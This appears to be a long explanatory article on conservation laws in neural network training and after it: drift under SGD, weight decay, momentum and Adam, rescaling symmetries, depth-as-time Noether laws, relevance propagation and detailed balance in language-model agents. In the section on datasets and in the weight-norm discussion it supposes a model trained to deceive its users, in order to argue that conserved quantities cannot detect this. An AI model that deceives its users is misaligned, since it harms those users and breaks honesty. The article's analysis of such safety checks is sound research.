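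For the balance law, C_h is 2. Deep networks don't satisfy the limit on the gradients in general, and theorems that do guarantee such a limit may not give its value. Engineers can impose one by *gradient clipping*, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length G to that length. Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, so the first-order term still vanishes, and in every run the balance can change by at most τ²G² per step. With τ = 0.001 and G = 1, the drift is at most 0.00005 after 50 steps and at most 1 after a million.

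Marcotte and colleagues tested their bound with plain SGD, without momentum or weight decay. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and a transformer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each step size, between 0.001 and 0.005, they trained ten copies of the ResNet and eight of the transformer. In both networks the drift grew at a rate proportional to τ², as the bound suggests. But each run lasted only 50 steps, so the tests support this scaling at the very start of training and not much beyond it.

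### Large steps and the edge of stability

With larger steps, the drift can remove most of a conserved quantity. Near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance in a direction with curvature c by 1 − ηc at each step, so it can settle there only if c is below 2/η. The *sharpness* is the largest curvature in any direction. When every training step uses the full dataset, the sharpness often rises until it hovers near 2/η, a regime known as the *edge of stability*.

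For the single neuron with target 1, the balance B = w₁² − w₂² determines how sharp the solution is. A perfect fit has w₁w₂ = 1, and its sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which equals √(B² + 4). A solution with B = 3 has sharpness 3.6. If η = 0.6, gradient descent can't settle at that solution because its sharpness exceeds 2/η, which is about 3.3. Starting from w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 as before, gradient descent loses about three quarters of the balance that gradient flow would conserve and ends at a solution with B ≈ 0.785.

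Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, measured the effect in ReLU networks without biases by tracking the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of neighbouring layers. With steps small enough to imitate gradient flow, the difference changed by less than 0.003 per cent. With larger steps, the total drift over a run grew as a power of η, with an exponent usually between about 1.1 and 1.6, depending on the architecture, loss and network width. Medeiros also reports that the drift increased 5,500-fold at the edge of stability.

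A power below 2 is compatible with the τ² scaling that Marcotte and colleagues found over 50 steps. While training is far from finished, a fixed number of steps produces a drift proportional to η². Once part of the problem has converged, larger steps also mean fewer steps with a sizeable gradient, so the total drift from that part is roughly proportional to η. A run that includes both situations gives a power between 1 and 2. In the single neuron, the fall from 0.042 to 0.019 corresponds to a power of about 1.2.

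The preprint has one author, Medeiros, who trained only small networks, mostly with two layers, on 200 synthetic data points using a laptop processor. The formula for the drift in one step has a sound proof, which applies the calculation above to whole layers. Some of the other "theorems" are partly fits to measurements, such as the one that gives the power for two-layer linear networks as 1.10 ± 0.01. The theory of the total drift also has a gap. It assumes that the layers start balanced and splits the network into parts with one weight per layer, but in such a part a balance of zero stays at zero, as the factor 1 − η²e² shows. The measured powers are more trustworthy than the explanation, but they vary more than the headline range suggests, reaching 1.72 in networks with eight layers.

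### Weight decay

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, in addition to the gradient step. In the limit of small steps, each weight obeys w′ = −∂L/∂w − λw. The gradient terms cancel as they did before, which leaves

d/dt (w₁² − w₂²) = −2λ(w₁² − w₂²).

The balance therefore shrinks as e^(−2λt), where t is the step size η times the number of steps. If η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, t is 10,000 after 100,000 steps, and about 14 per cent of the original balance is left.

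With weight decay, the conserved quantity becomes e^(2λt)(w₁² − w₂²), which depends on time. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for all the usual losses, replacing the weights θ with e^(λt)θ in an ordinary conservation law gives a law under weight decay, and that every law under weight decay arises this way. Weight decay therefore leaves the number of laws unchanged but makes them less informative, because two runs that start with very different balances both end up with balances close to zero.

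With finite steps, weight decay and drift combine in one exact formula:

new balance = (1 − ηλ)² × old balance + η²(g₁² − g₂²).

*Neural Mechanics* derived a continuous version of this and tested it on VGG-16, a deep image classifier, over 100 passes through the Tiny ImageNet dataset. The calculated curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly. However, the calculation uses gradient sizes recorded during the same run, so it cannot forecast the drift from the starting weights.

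Finite steps have a one-sided effect on weights that feed into a normalisation. Gradient flow conserves the squared length ‖w‖² of these weights. But the gradient is at right angles to w, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step of SGD adds η²‖g‖² to ‖w‖². Without weight decay ‖w‖² can only grow, while with weight decay the growth and the shrinkage can come to offset each other. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, gives the exact condition for a run whose statistics have stopped changing:

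(2γ − γ²) × average of ‖w‖² = η² × average of ‖g‖², with γ = ηλ.

By then, the size of the weights depends on the training settings and the gradients, and the starting value of ‖w‖² no longer appears in the formula.

### Momentum

With *momentum*, each step depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one, so the weights move as if they had inertia. This once looked like a way to bring Noether's theorem back, because the lack of inertia is one reason why gradient flow has no action. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, modelled gradient descent with momentum as a particle moving through a landscape with friction:

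(η/2)(1 + β)θ″ + (1 − β)θ′ = −∇L(θ).

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how long earlier gradients keep their influence. Even at β = 0, the finite step size adds an inertia term to the equation, which Tanaka and Kunin call implicit acceleration. The equation has a Lagrangian, which is the kinetic energy minus the loss. The whole difference is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time to represent friction.

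But a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of this Lagrangian. Rescaling w₁ and w₂ also rescales their velocities, which changes the kinetic energy. Noether's theorem then gives no conserved quantity. Tanaka and Kunin used a more general form of the theorem to find the rate at which the would-be conserved quantity changes.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, worked out which exact laws exist for motion of this kind. In linear networks, the useful symmetries are now the rotations, because they leave the kinetic energy unchanged. For the network UVᵀx with 2×2 matrices, the one conserved quantity is

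e^(τt)(u₁·u₂′ − u₁′·u₂ + v₁·v₂′ − v₁′·v₂),

where τ is the strength of the friction. It resembles angular momentum, and it depends on time and velocity as well as on the weights. This single law replaces the three that hold under gradient flow, and it comes from the rotation, which gave none there. The new law is also less useful than it looks. Training normally starts from rest, where the quantity is zero, so it has the same value in every run.

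A ReLU network allows rescalings but not these rotations, and Marcotte and colleagues found no conservation law for it. They proved that none exists for two-layer networks without biases, but for deeper networks they rely on computations with small examples.

The old quantities can still change slowly without an exact law. If β stays fixed while η becomes smaller, the inertia term in Tanaka and Kunin's equation disappears and the motion approaches gradient flow at a different speed, so the balance of a ReLU neuron is again nearly constant. However, repeating the one-step calculation with momentum shows that, while the gradients change slowly, the drift per step is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as large as in plain gradient descent at the same speed of learning. This factor is 19 for the common setting β = 0.9. Itin's condition for normalised layers gains almost the same factor when training uses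 momentum.

Momentum and weight decay together can also make a quantity oscillate. In another VGG-16 experiment, *Neural Mechanics* tracked the sum of a feature's weights in the final layer. The sum decayed smoothly with β = 0 or 0.9, but oscillated with β = 0.99.

### Adam

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives each weight its own step size. The step therefore no longer points along the gradient, and the first-order terms no longer cancel.

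In 2025, Marcotte and colleagues examined a simplified version of Adam whose averages have no memory, so each weight moves by exactly η against the sign of its gradient. In the example with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, both gradients are positive, so a step with η = 0.1 leads to 1.9 and 0.9. The balance drops from 3 to 2.8, while gradient descent only lowered it to 2.97. Smaller steps don't help, because ten steps of 0.01 also end at 1.9 and 0.9. Gradient descent conserves the balance in the limit of small steps, but this form of Adam doesn't.

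A different quantity, |w₁| − |w₂|, stays constant at 1 in the example, but this law exists only when each layer has a single weight. In wider two-layer linear networks, and in attention layers, a numerical search found no laws. Even the linear law for the final classification layer fails. Suppose a feature's weights for three classes have gradients 2, −1 and −1. The gradients add up to zero, but their signs add up to −1, so the simplified Adam raises the sum of the weights by η.

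Real Adam has memory, so these results don't strictly apply to it. Medeiros measured the drift under Adam in small networks and found that it grew as the step size η to the power 0.56, so halving η removes only about a third of the drift.

### What remains in a large training run

The table compares a quadratic law with a linear one.

| Training rule | Balance of a ReLU neuron | Sum of a feature's weights over all classes |
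|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | Exact | Exact |
| SGD | Approximate, with a change of η²(g₁² − g₂²) per step | Exact |
| SGD with weight decay | Shrinks towards zero, with the same drift on top | Shrinks by exactly the factor 1 − ηλ per step |
| SGD with momentum | No exact law, but nearly constant for small steps | Exact if training starts from rest |
| Simplified Adam | Fails even for very small steps | Fails with three or more classes |

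Engineers have trained most large language models with AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay. No one has proved that any of the laws in the table holds for AdamW, even approximately, and the results for simplified Adam suggest that they fail. Itin's condition for normalised layers does extend to AdamW, with an extra term because the update is no longer at right angles to the weights. But it describes the size at which the weights settle, and doesn't tie that size to their starting values. The experiments above used image classifiers, a transformer for film reviews and toy networks, so they don't show how fast the balances drift in a large language model.

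One exact relation does hold under every optimiser. For a ReLU neuron, w₁g₁ = w₂g₂ for every batch and at every step, because this follows from the symmetry of the loss alone. It restricts the gradient the optimiser receives, but not the path the weights then take.

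## What does a quantity conserved in training tell us about a model's behaviour?

The AI safety researcher Lucius Bushnaq called training's conserved quantities "mostly boring" after comparing them with energy. Two balls of gas with different energies behave differently, but two networks that differ only by a rescaling compute the same function, even though their balances differ. In Bushnaq's view, the conserved quantities are little more than coordinates along directions in weight space where the loss is flat. They may help with bookkeeping in a long calculation about training, but they don't explain what a model does.

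Two short arguments make this objection exact. Neither comes from Bushnaq or from the papers discussed below.

### Every level set contains every function

Take the single ReLU neuron again, f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. Its balance w₁² − w₂² is −3. If we multiply w₁ by a and divide w₂ by a, the function stays the same and the balance becomes

a² − 4/a².

As a grows from nearly zero to very large values, this expression takes every real value. With w₁ ≈ 31.6 and w₂ ≈ 0.063, for example, the balance is 1,000 and the function hasn't changed. A neuron with a balance of 1,000 can compute any function that a neuron with a balance of −3 can, whereas a pendulum with E = 1/2 can't swing past 60 degrees.

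In a two-layer ReLU network, we can rescale each hidden neuron separately without changing the network's function, so any function the network can compute is compatible with any list of balances. The same is true of an attention head whose matrices have full rank. For every symmetric matrix C, we can choose Q and K so that QKᵀ is unchanged and QᵀQ − KᵀK = C. A suitable change of basis reduces this claim to one equation per column, x − n/x = c with n positive, which has a positive solution for every c.

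Any undiscovered law that holds for every dataset would have the same problem. Its gradient would be the direction of a symmetry, so we could always raise or lower the conserved quantity a little without changing the function the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes a method called teleportation, which moves the weights along a symmetry in the middle of training to reach a point with larger gradients. Anyone who can edit a model's weights can therefore change these conserved quantities without changing its behaviour.

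The argument has one gap, because gradient flow can't always reach every part of a level set. For example, take a two-layer ReLU network with a single output and no biases, in which every outgoing weight starts out positive and larger than the length of its neuron's ingoing weights. The balance law keeps the square of each outgoing weight at or above a fixed positive number, so the weight can't reach zero and stays positive. The output is a sum of these positive weights times values that are never negative, so the conservation law guarantees that the output never becomes negative, whatever the training data.

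This result doesn't extend to networks with two or more outputs, such as language models, which have an output for every token in their vocabulary. In these networks, a neuron's outgoing weights form a vector, which can turn to point in any direction without shrinking to zero.

### The same value for every dataset

The second argument doesn't use symmetries. Suppose we train two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one on ordinary conversations and the other on conversations that teach it to deceive its users. Under gradient flow, a quantity conserved for every dataset keeps its starting value in both copies, so it is the same in both after training. A safety test that uses only such quantities therefore gives both models the same result.

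The value of a quantity conserved in training contains no information about what the network has learned, because we could have computed it from the initial weights before anyone collected the data.

This argument does not cover laws that hold only for certain datasets, such as laws that come from data augmentation. It also does not cover the drift caused by finite training steps, which depends on the gradients and therefore on the data. In real training, the balances can therefore contain some information about the data, but only to the extent that the conservation law fails.

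### Equivalent networks can learn at different speeds

Networks that compute the same function can still learn differently. As Zhao and colleagues point out, two points related by a symmetry have the same loss but may have different gradients. In the single neuron, let s = w₁w₂ be the slope of the function for positive inputs, with w₁ positive, and let B be the balance. Under gradient flow,

s′ = −(w₁² + w₂²) dL/ds = −√(B² + 4s²) dL/ds.

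At s = 0.1, the square root is 0.2 if B = 0 and about 3 if B = 3. The network with B = 3 computes the same function as the one with B = 0 but starts to learn about 15 times as fast.

*Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* proves a similar result for a network that depends on the ratio u/v of two weights. Gradient flow conserves λ = u² + v², and the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/λ), so the guaranteed rate is faster when λ is smaller. In the paper's experiments on two-layer networks with 50 hidden neurons and one of four activation functions, the number of training steps needed was correlated with the conserved quantity. But the experimenters varied this quantity by changing the variance of the starting weights, which generally changes the starting function too. The correlation therefore can't show how much of the effect is due to the conserved quantity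 itself.

The evidence on *generalisation*, or performance on new data, is weaker. The same paper measured the sharpness of the solutions instead of their test accuracy, because earlier work suggests that sharp minima generalise badly. In linear networks with 750 weights, 700 of the curvatures at the minimum were close to zero, and the other 50 tended to be larger when the conserved quantity was larger. But the training targets in this experiment determined all 50 entries of the linear map, so all networks that fitted them perfectly computed the same function and would perform equally well on new data, however sharp their minima. The result is therefore better evidence for Bushnaq's objection than against it. For nonlinear networks, where solutions can differ on new inputs, the paper found a more complicated relation between sharpness and the conserved quantity.

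The total balance also varies little under standard initialisation. In 1,000 random starts for each of several network shapes, it clustered around a value that depends on the layer sizes. Two models with the same architecture and initialisation method will therefore usually have similar totals, whatever their developers train them to do.

### The starting balance can affect what a network learns

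The strongest reply to Bushnaq comes from Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*. They solved the training of a very small model exactly and showed that its conserved quantity can affect which function it learns. The model has several inputs and one hidden neuron without a ReLU. With two inputs it computes

f(x₁, x₂) = a(px₁ + qx₂),

and its conserved balance is δ = a² − p² − q².

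Suppose there is one training example, with input (1, 0) and target 1. Fitting it requires a slope of 1 for x₁ but leaves the slope for x₂ open. Because x₂ is zero in the example, the gradient for q is zero and q never changes, so a² − p² is constant too. At the end of training ap = 1, which together with that constant determines a, and the slope for x₂ is a times the original q. The table shows three networks that start with the same function, 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂.

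| Starting a | Starting p and q | δ | Function after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.0 | x₁ + 0.10x₂ |
| 0.376 | 0.266 | 0 | x₁ + 0.27x₂ |
| 0.05 | 2 | −8.0 | x₁ + 0.97x₂ |

All three networks fit the training example perfectly, but on the new input (0, 1) the first outputs 0.10 and the last outputs 0.97. They had the same starting function and training data, and differed only by a rescaling.

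Kunin and colleagues prove the general rule. Let β be the list of the network's slopes, here (ap, aq), and β₀ its starting value. If δ = 0, gradient flow selects, among all the functions that fit the data, the one that minimises

(2/3)‖β‖^(3/2) − ‖β₀‖^(1/2) × (the component of β in the direction of β₀).

The first term favours small slopes, and the second favours keeping the direction of the starting function. For other values of δ, the two terms have a different form, and when δ is very negative, the second dominates. The theorem assumes that β never passes through zero and that training ends in a perfect fit.

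In wider linear networks whose starting weights have a suitable structure, the balance also affects which solution training finds. If the weights start balanced, training tends to find simpler maps of low rank, which combine the inputs in only a few independent ways. This tendency mostly disappears if they start strongly unbalanced.

The balance has a different effect in ReLU networks, because a neuron's ingoing weights determine which inputs activate it. For a given error signal, these weights change direction at a rate proportional to the size of the outgoing weights divided by the size of the ingoing weights. If we double the outgoing weights and halve the ingoing ones, the network computes the same function, but the ingoing weights change direction four times as fast.

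To test this, Kunin and colleagues trained wide two-layer ReLU networks on data from a narrow "teacher" network, varying the balance without changing the starting function. When the overall scale of the weights was small and the outgoing weights were larger than the ingoing ones, the neurons quickly lined up with the teacher's. In a sweep over networks with 100 inputs, starting this way also gave the lowest test loss. With larger ingoing weights, the neurons didn't line up.

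Further experiments used more realistic networks and made the first layer's starting weights smaller, so that this layer learned faster than the rest. In image classifiers, this made the first layer's filters look more like edge detectors. In a synthetic task with a hierarchical structure, the network needed fewer examples to learn. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the researchers shrank only the embedding's starting weights, which make up less than 6 per cent of the network's weights. The network then took much less time to go from memorising its training examples to solving new ones.

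Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that stochastic gradient descent breaks the conservation laws. Their experiments are good evidence that the relative size of the layers at the start of training matters, but it could matter even if nothing were conserved.

### Influence is not a bound

Bushnaq is right that the balance of a finished network gives no information about its function. But these results show that before or during training, the balance helps determine what the network will learn. Two networks that behave identically can learn different things from the same data if their balances differ.

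This influence still doesn't limit what a network can do. If the three networks in the table are given a second training example, with input (0, 1) and target 5, they will all learn x₁ + 5x₂, whatever their value of δ, because the data now determine both slopes. If the target is −5, they will learn x₁ − 5x₂ instead. The conserved quantity affects the learned function only where the data don't determine it. In a large model the data leave a great deal undetermined, so the influence could be considerable, but nobody has a formula for it like the one for the single neuron. Kunin and colleagues name the extension to deeper nonlinear networks as the main limitation of their theory.

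The starting balance's influence on behaviour also depends on the optimiser. Zhao and colleagues describe training methods that are unaffected by rescaling, such as Path-SGD, which measures each step by the products of weights along paths through the network. With such a method, equivalent starting points lead to equivalent trained networks, so the starting balance has no effect on behaviour.

A developer can therefore use the balance as a setting, much like the learning rate. The choice may speed up training or make some solutions more likely than others. But the balance can't support a safety guarantee because, by the level-set argument, it doesn't separate safe models from unsafe ones.

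### Symmetries of one particular solution

The symmetries discussed so far come from the architecture and hold at every setting of the weights. A trained network can also have symmetries that depend on the solution reached in training.

A ReLU neuron is *dead* if the weighted sum that enters it is negative for every training input. It then outputs zero on all of these inputs, so changing its outgoing weights doesn't affect the loss. The gradients for all its weights are zero, so training conserves each weight separately, whereas an ordinary neuron has a single balance law.

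The opposite case is a neuron that is active on every training input, so the ReLU never affects it. Several such neurons in a layer act as a small linear network, so they obey the additional conservation laws of linear layers as well as their own balance laws.

We can tell from laws like these that the network is simpler than it looks, since an engineer could delete the dead neurons and replace the always-active ones with a single linear map. But this information comes from which laws hold, not from the conserved values, and it is easier to get by recording how often each neuron is active.

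Changing a dead neuron's outgoing weights leaves the training loss unchanged but, unlike the earlier symmetries, may change the function on other inputs. Suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network contains a neuron that computes max(0, x − 2) and has an outgoing weight c. The neuron outputs zero throughout training, so c has zero gradient and keeps its random starting value. This holds even with Adam, as long as there is no weight decay, because Adam doesn't move a weight whose gradient has always been zero. If a user later enters x = 5, the neuron adds 3c to the output.

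In this case the conserved value does affect behaviour, and the level-set argument doesn't apply. More training on the same kind of data won't correct what the network does at x = 5. Knowing the conserved quantity doesn't help us much in finding such problems, though, because it is just a weight, and to learn what that weight does we have to analyse the network on inputs outside the training data.

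*Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* uses the same difference. Networks related by an exact symmetry of the function give the same output on every input, so the paper constructs transformations that preserve the output on only one chosen input. It applies them to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and combines the resulting variants' predictions by voting. This ensemble was more robust to a one-step adversarial attack than ensembles of randomly altered copies, but the benefit was negligible against a stronger attack with many steps.

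Bushnaq doubted that symmetries of particular solutions would be more interesting. The dead neuron shows that such symmetries can matter for behaviour, but we learn nothing from its conserved weights that we wouldn't learn by inspecting the network directly.

### Symmetries before training

Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher at PIBBSS, agrees that the rescaling symmetries are uninteresting and suggests looking at the network before training, when its weights are random and their probability distribution has a symmetry. Each input to the network produces a list of weighted sums in a given layer. If every weight is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, rotating the lists for several inputs in the same way gives a result exactly as probable as the original. This symmetry leaves a probability distribution unchanged, whereas the earlier ones left a function or a loss unchanged.

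A wide layer has very many such rotations, and physicists use them to simplify calculations about random networks. Training breaks the symmetry, because the data make some directions more important than others. Vaintrob hopes that some parts of partly trained networks keep approximate symmetries of this type, and that these could be more informative than the exact symmetries of the loss.

He also says he doesn't know how to write down explicit conserved quantities for them, so this is still a research direction. Even if it succeeds, a symmetry of the distribution would most directly give probabilities for a network drawn at random. A safety guarantee would need a further argument connecting those probabilities to the one network a developer has trained.

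## Can a variational principle give a trained network conserved quantities?

After training, the weights are fixed, but the network still transforms each input layer by layer. If we treat depth as time, we can prove two conservation laws for this process. One comes from a symmetry of the layers and the other from the way training sets the weights. Both involve the gradient of a loss, and computing a loss usually requires knowing the correct answer.

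### Depth as time

If a residual network has many layers, and each makes only a small correction to the list of activations x, a differential equation approximates the network:

x′ = f(x, θ).

The prime now means the rate of change with depth t, and θ stands for the weights, which may vary with depth. The loss L depends on the activations at the final depth.

Suppose we nudge the activations at some depth and let the remaining layers run as usual. The *costate* p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that depth, so it tells us how much any small nudge would change the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works out p at every layer on its way back from the output. In continuous form, its rule is

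p′ = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀp,

where ∂f/∂x is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The costate plays the part that momentum plays in mechanics.

### Layers with a symmetry

Suppose every layer is equivariant under the same continuous group, such as the rotations of a plane. A rotation by a small angle ε changes x to x + εAx, where the matrix A is the group's *generator*. In the plane, A turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). Because the layer is equivariant, its correction rotates with its input:

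f(x + εAx, θ) = f(x, θ) + εAf(x, θ), to first order in ε.

Comparing the terms in ε gives (∂f/∂x)Ax = Af. Therefore

d/dt (pᵀAx) = −pᵀ(∂f/∂x)Ax + pᵀAf = 0,

and pᵀAx has the same value at every layer.

This value is the rate at which the loss changes when we start to rotate the activations. Rotating them at layer 3 has the same effect as rotating them at layer 30, because the layers in between pass the rotation on. The law is the chain rule applied to equivariant layers, so it holds for random weights as well as trained ones, and it stays exact with separate layers instead of continuous depth. If rotating the final activations doesn't affect the loss, the conserved value is zero for every input.

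Equivariance is a strong assumption, and a trained transformer block generally has no continuous symmetry that satisfies it. A residual ReLU network without biases has a scaling symmetry, because multiplying its activations by a positive number multiplies every correction by the same number. The generator is then the identity matrix, so pᵀx stays constant across layers.

### Weights that training has settled

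The second law doesn't need equivariant layers, but it does need trained weights. Suppose that training minimises the loss plus a cost R(θ) for the weights, added up over all depths. Weight decay corresponds to a cost of this type. The *control Hamiltonian*, a counterpart of energy from the theory of optimal control, is

H = pᵀf(x, θ) + R(θ).

Despite its name, it isn't the energy that designers build into Hamiltonian networks to model physical systems. Its partial derivatives give the two equations of motion, x′ = ∂H/∂p and p′ = −∂H/∂x. If the weights are stationary, a slight change to them at any depth leaves the total cost the same to first order, so ∂H/∂θ = 0. Then

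H′ = (∂H/∂x)·x′ + (∂H/∂p)·p′ + (∂H/∂θ)·θ′ = −p′·x′ + x′·p′ + 0 = 0.

So H is constant through the layers, on four premises:

- Training has reached a stationary point, though engineers often stop large runs earlier.
- The weights at each depth are free to differ, and they change smoothly with depth.
- Every layer has the same form and the same cost.
- Depth is continuous. The law comes from a symmetry under small shifts in depth, and a network with 48 separate layers has no shift smaller than one layer, so H is at best nearly constant.

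When the training set has more than one example, all the examples share the same weights, so training balances only the sum of their gradients. The conserved H therefore contains a sum of pᵀf over the whole training set, and a single input's contribution can vary from layer to layer.

Take layers of the form f = Wσ(x), where σ is the nonlinear function, with the cost (λ/2)‖W‖². Stationarity makes the sum of pσ(x)ᵀ over the examples equal to −λW. Substituting this into H gives

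H = −(λ/2)‖W‖².

In this case, the law is that every layer's weight matrix has the same Frobenius norm. We can check this from the weights alone, but it also holds for a network trained to deceive its users.

### The need for a label

A network with one activation and one weight per layer obeys both laws. Let x′ = θx over a total depth of 1, with input 1, target 2, half the squared error as the loss, and λ = 0.1. The best weight is θ ≈ 0.676 at every depth. The activation x grows from 1 to 1.966 while p goes from −0.068 to −0.034, and their product px stays at −0.068 throughout.

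If we keep the network and the input but change the target to 3, the activations stay the same, but p at the output becomes −1.034 and px becomes −2.03 at every depth. The conserved value therefore depends on the target as well as on the activations. When a user asks a question whose answer nobody knows, we have no target, so we can't compute p from this loss.

In *Where Is Noether's Principle in Machine Learning?*, a 2024 post that treats depth as time, Gadzinski answered "yes" to whether Noether's theorem applies and "not sure!" to whether the conserved quantities are meaningful. *Noether's Theorem and Machine Learning*, a short survey, notes that the post also proves a discrete version of Noether's principle, which is useful because real networks have separate layers. Gadzinski's doubt still seems right, since the first law above restates the chain rule and the second can reduce to a statement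 about weight norms.

### Relevance is conserved by definition

We don't need a label if we differentiate an output, such as the score a classifier gives to "cat", instead of the loss. In a ReLU network without biases, the sum pᵀx then equals that score at every layer. Each term in the sum is the part of the score attributed to one activation or, at the input, to one pixel.

This is the simplest case of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a method for explaining a network's decisions that Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP treats the score as the output's "relevance" and works backwards, with each neuron dividing its relevance among the neurons that feed it. The rule requires the shares to add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. If the totals at two layers differ, the code has a bug or a bias term has absorbed some relevance.

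Equal totals don't show that the explanation is right. Suppose the score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ and both inputs are 1, so the score is 1. Dividing the score in proportion to the contributions gives relevances of 3 and −2. A rule that counts only positive contributions gives 1 and 0, and an equal split gives ½ and ½. All three conserve the total. But setting x₂ to zero raises the score to 3, and only the first explanation shows that x₂ lowered the score.

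Researchers therefore test explanations by changing the network or its input. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed giving some layers random weights, reasoning that this should change an explanation of the trained network. Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf tested LRP this way in 2020 and found that several of its rules barely responded when the later layers became random. They traced the problem to repeated averaging. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron behind it and 40 per cent to the other. If all the relevance starts at one neuron, the split after five layers is 50.016 to 49.984. Starting at the other neuron gives almost the same result, so explanations of two different classes become nearly identical even though the total is conserved.

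Alexander Binder and colleagues replied in 2023 that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank explanations. Strongly active channels in the early layers will probably still contribute strongly after the later layers are randomised, so a good explanation should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noisy explanations can do well in the test. Defenders of LRP can also choose different rules for different layers, while the proof by Sixt and colleagues concerns rules that use only positive contributions. The conserved total can't settle the dispute, because it is the same for good and bad explanations.

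### Vastola's substitute for noisy systems

Both laws for depth depend on a loss that somebody chose. If we look instead at how a system moves by itself, there is usually no useful action, as Vastola points out. His substitute works for systems with noise. Suppose a state x now moves through ordinary time according to

x′ = f(x) + noise,

where the noise has strength D, equal in all directions. The system can get from one state to another in a given time by many routes. When the noise is weak, by far the most likely route is the one that minimises

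S = ∫ ‖x′ − f(x)‖²/(4D) dt.

The integrand measures how hard the noise has to push the system away from its natural motion. S is an action, so Noether's theorem applies to the most likely route even when f is not a gradient. If f doesn't change with time, the route conserves a kind of energy, (‖x′‖² − ‖f‖²)/(4D). If f doesn't depend on one coordinate, the route conserves the momentum in that direction, (x′ᵢ − fᵢ)/(2D). A rotational symmetry gives a conserved angular momentum.

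Vastola applies this to a standard model of decision-making, in which evidence starts at 0 and moves randomly until it reaches +1 or −1. Suppose the drift is 0.5 per second towards +1, the right answer, but the evidence reaches −1 after two seconds. Apart from effects of the decision boundaries, momentum conservation means that the most likely route has a constant speed of 0.5 per second towards −1, so the noise must contribute −1 per second. The wrong decision most likely came from a steady run of contrary evidence rather than a sudden burst. In a model with three stable states, the system moves fairly directly between two of them at high energy but passes through the third at low energy.

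Without noise, x′ always equals f(x), so all three quantities are zero, as Vastola acknowledges. A trained network that computes its output without randomness therefore has zero energy in this sense, whatever it computes. A language model samples its words at random, but the samples are discrete, and the theorem assumes continuous noise in every direction.

Even for a suitable system, the most likely route only shows how a failure would probably unfold if it happened. When noise is weak, the size of S also gives a rough idea of how rare the failure is, but it doesn't rule the failure out.

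### Detailed balance in language-model agents

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, looked for a variational principle in rollouts. They define an agent's state as all the information it keeps between steps, and count how often a model moves from one state to another. Their conjecture is that these moves tend to satisfy *detailed balance*, a condition from the physics of systems in equilibrium:

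π(f)P(g|f) = π(g)P(f|g).

Here f and g are two states, π(f) is the long-run share of time the agent spends in f, and P(g|f) is the probability of moving from f to g in one step. In the long run, the agent then moves from f to g as often as from g to f. Detailed balance also implies that every state has a height, or *potential* V, such that

log(P(g|f)/P(f|g)) = V(f) − V(g),

in suitable units. The agent is more likely to move downhill than back up. Around any closed loop of states the differences in height cancel, which gives a way to test the condition without first estimating V.

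In the main test, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26), such as WIZARDS or BUZZY, and had to produce another. Three models each made 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, which left little to test. For example, Claude moved from BUZZY to TURKEY 1,254 times but never from TURKEY back to BUZZY. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 words, including 140 groups of three with moves between every pair. Within the measurement error, the model was about as likely to go around each group in one direction as in the other.

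A larger test used an agent that combined several models to fit mathematical formulas to data. The agent made 50,228 moves between 7,484 formulas. Song and colleagues estimated the potentials, then calculated the correlation r between the two sides of the equation above. Because fitting the potentials creates some correlation even in meaningless data, they repeated the analysis with randomised moves. They also simulated moves that obey detailed balance, to see how high r could be with the same amount of data.

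| Task and model | Pairs of states | r, randomised moves | r, measured | r, simulated detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas, several models | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15, Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
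| Words with a sum divisible by 10, Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random strings, Qwen2.5 models | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The random strings were a control whose states have no meaning for the model. The other tasks came closer to detailed balance than the controls did, but all fell short of the simulated values, and two have too few pairs to show much. The correlations also leave out most of the observed connections. In the formula task, the agent moved in both directions between 1,373 pairs of states and in only one direction between 18,935 pairs. Most of the one-way moves occurred once, so they may reflect a shortage of data more than a failure of detailed balance.

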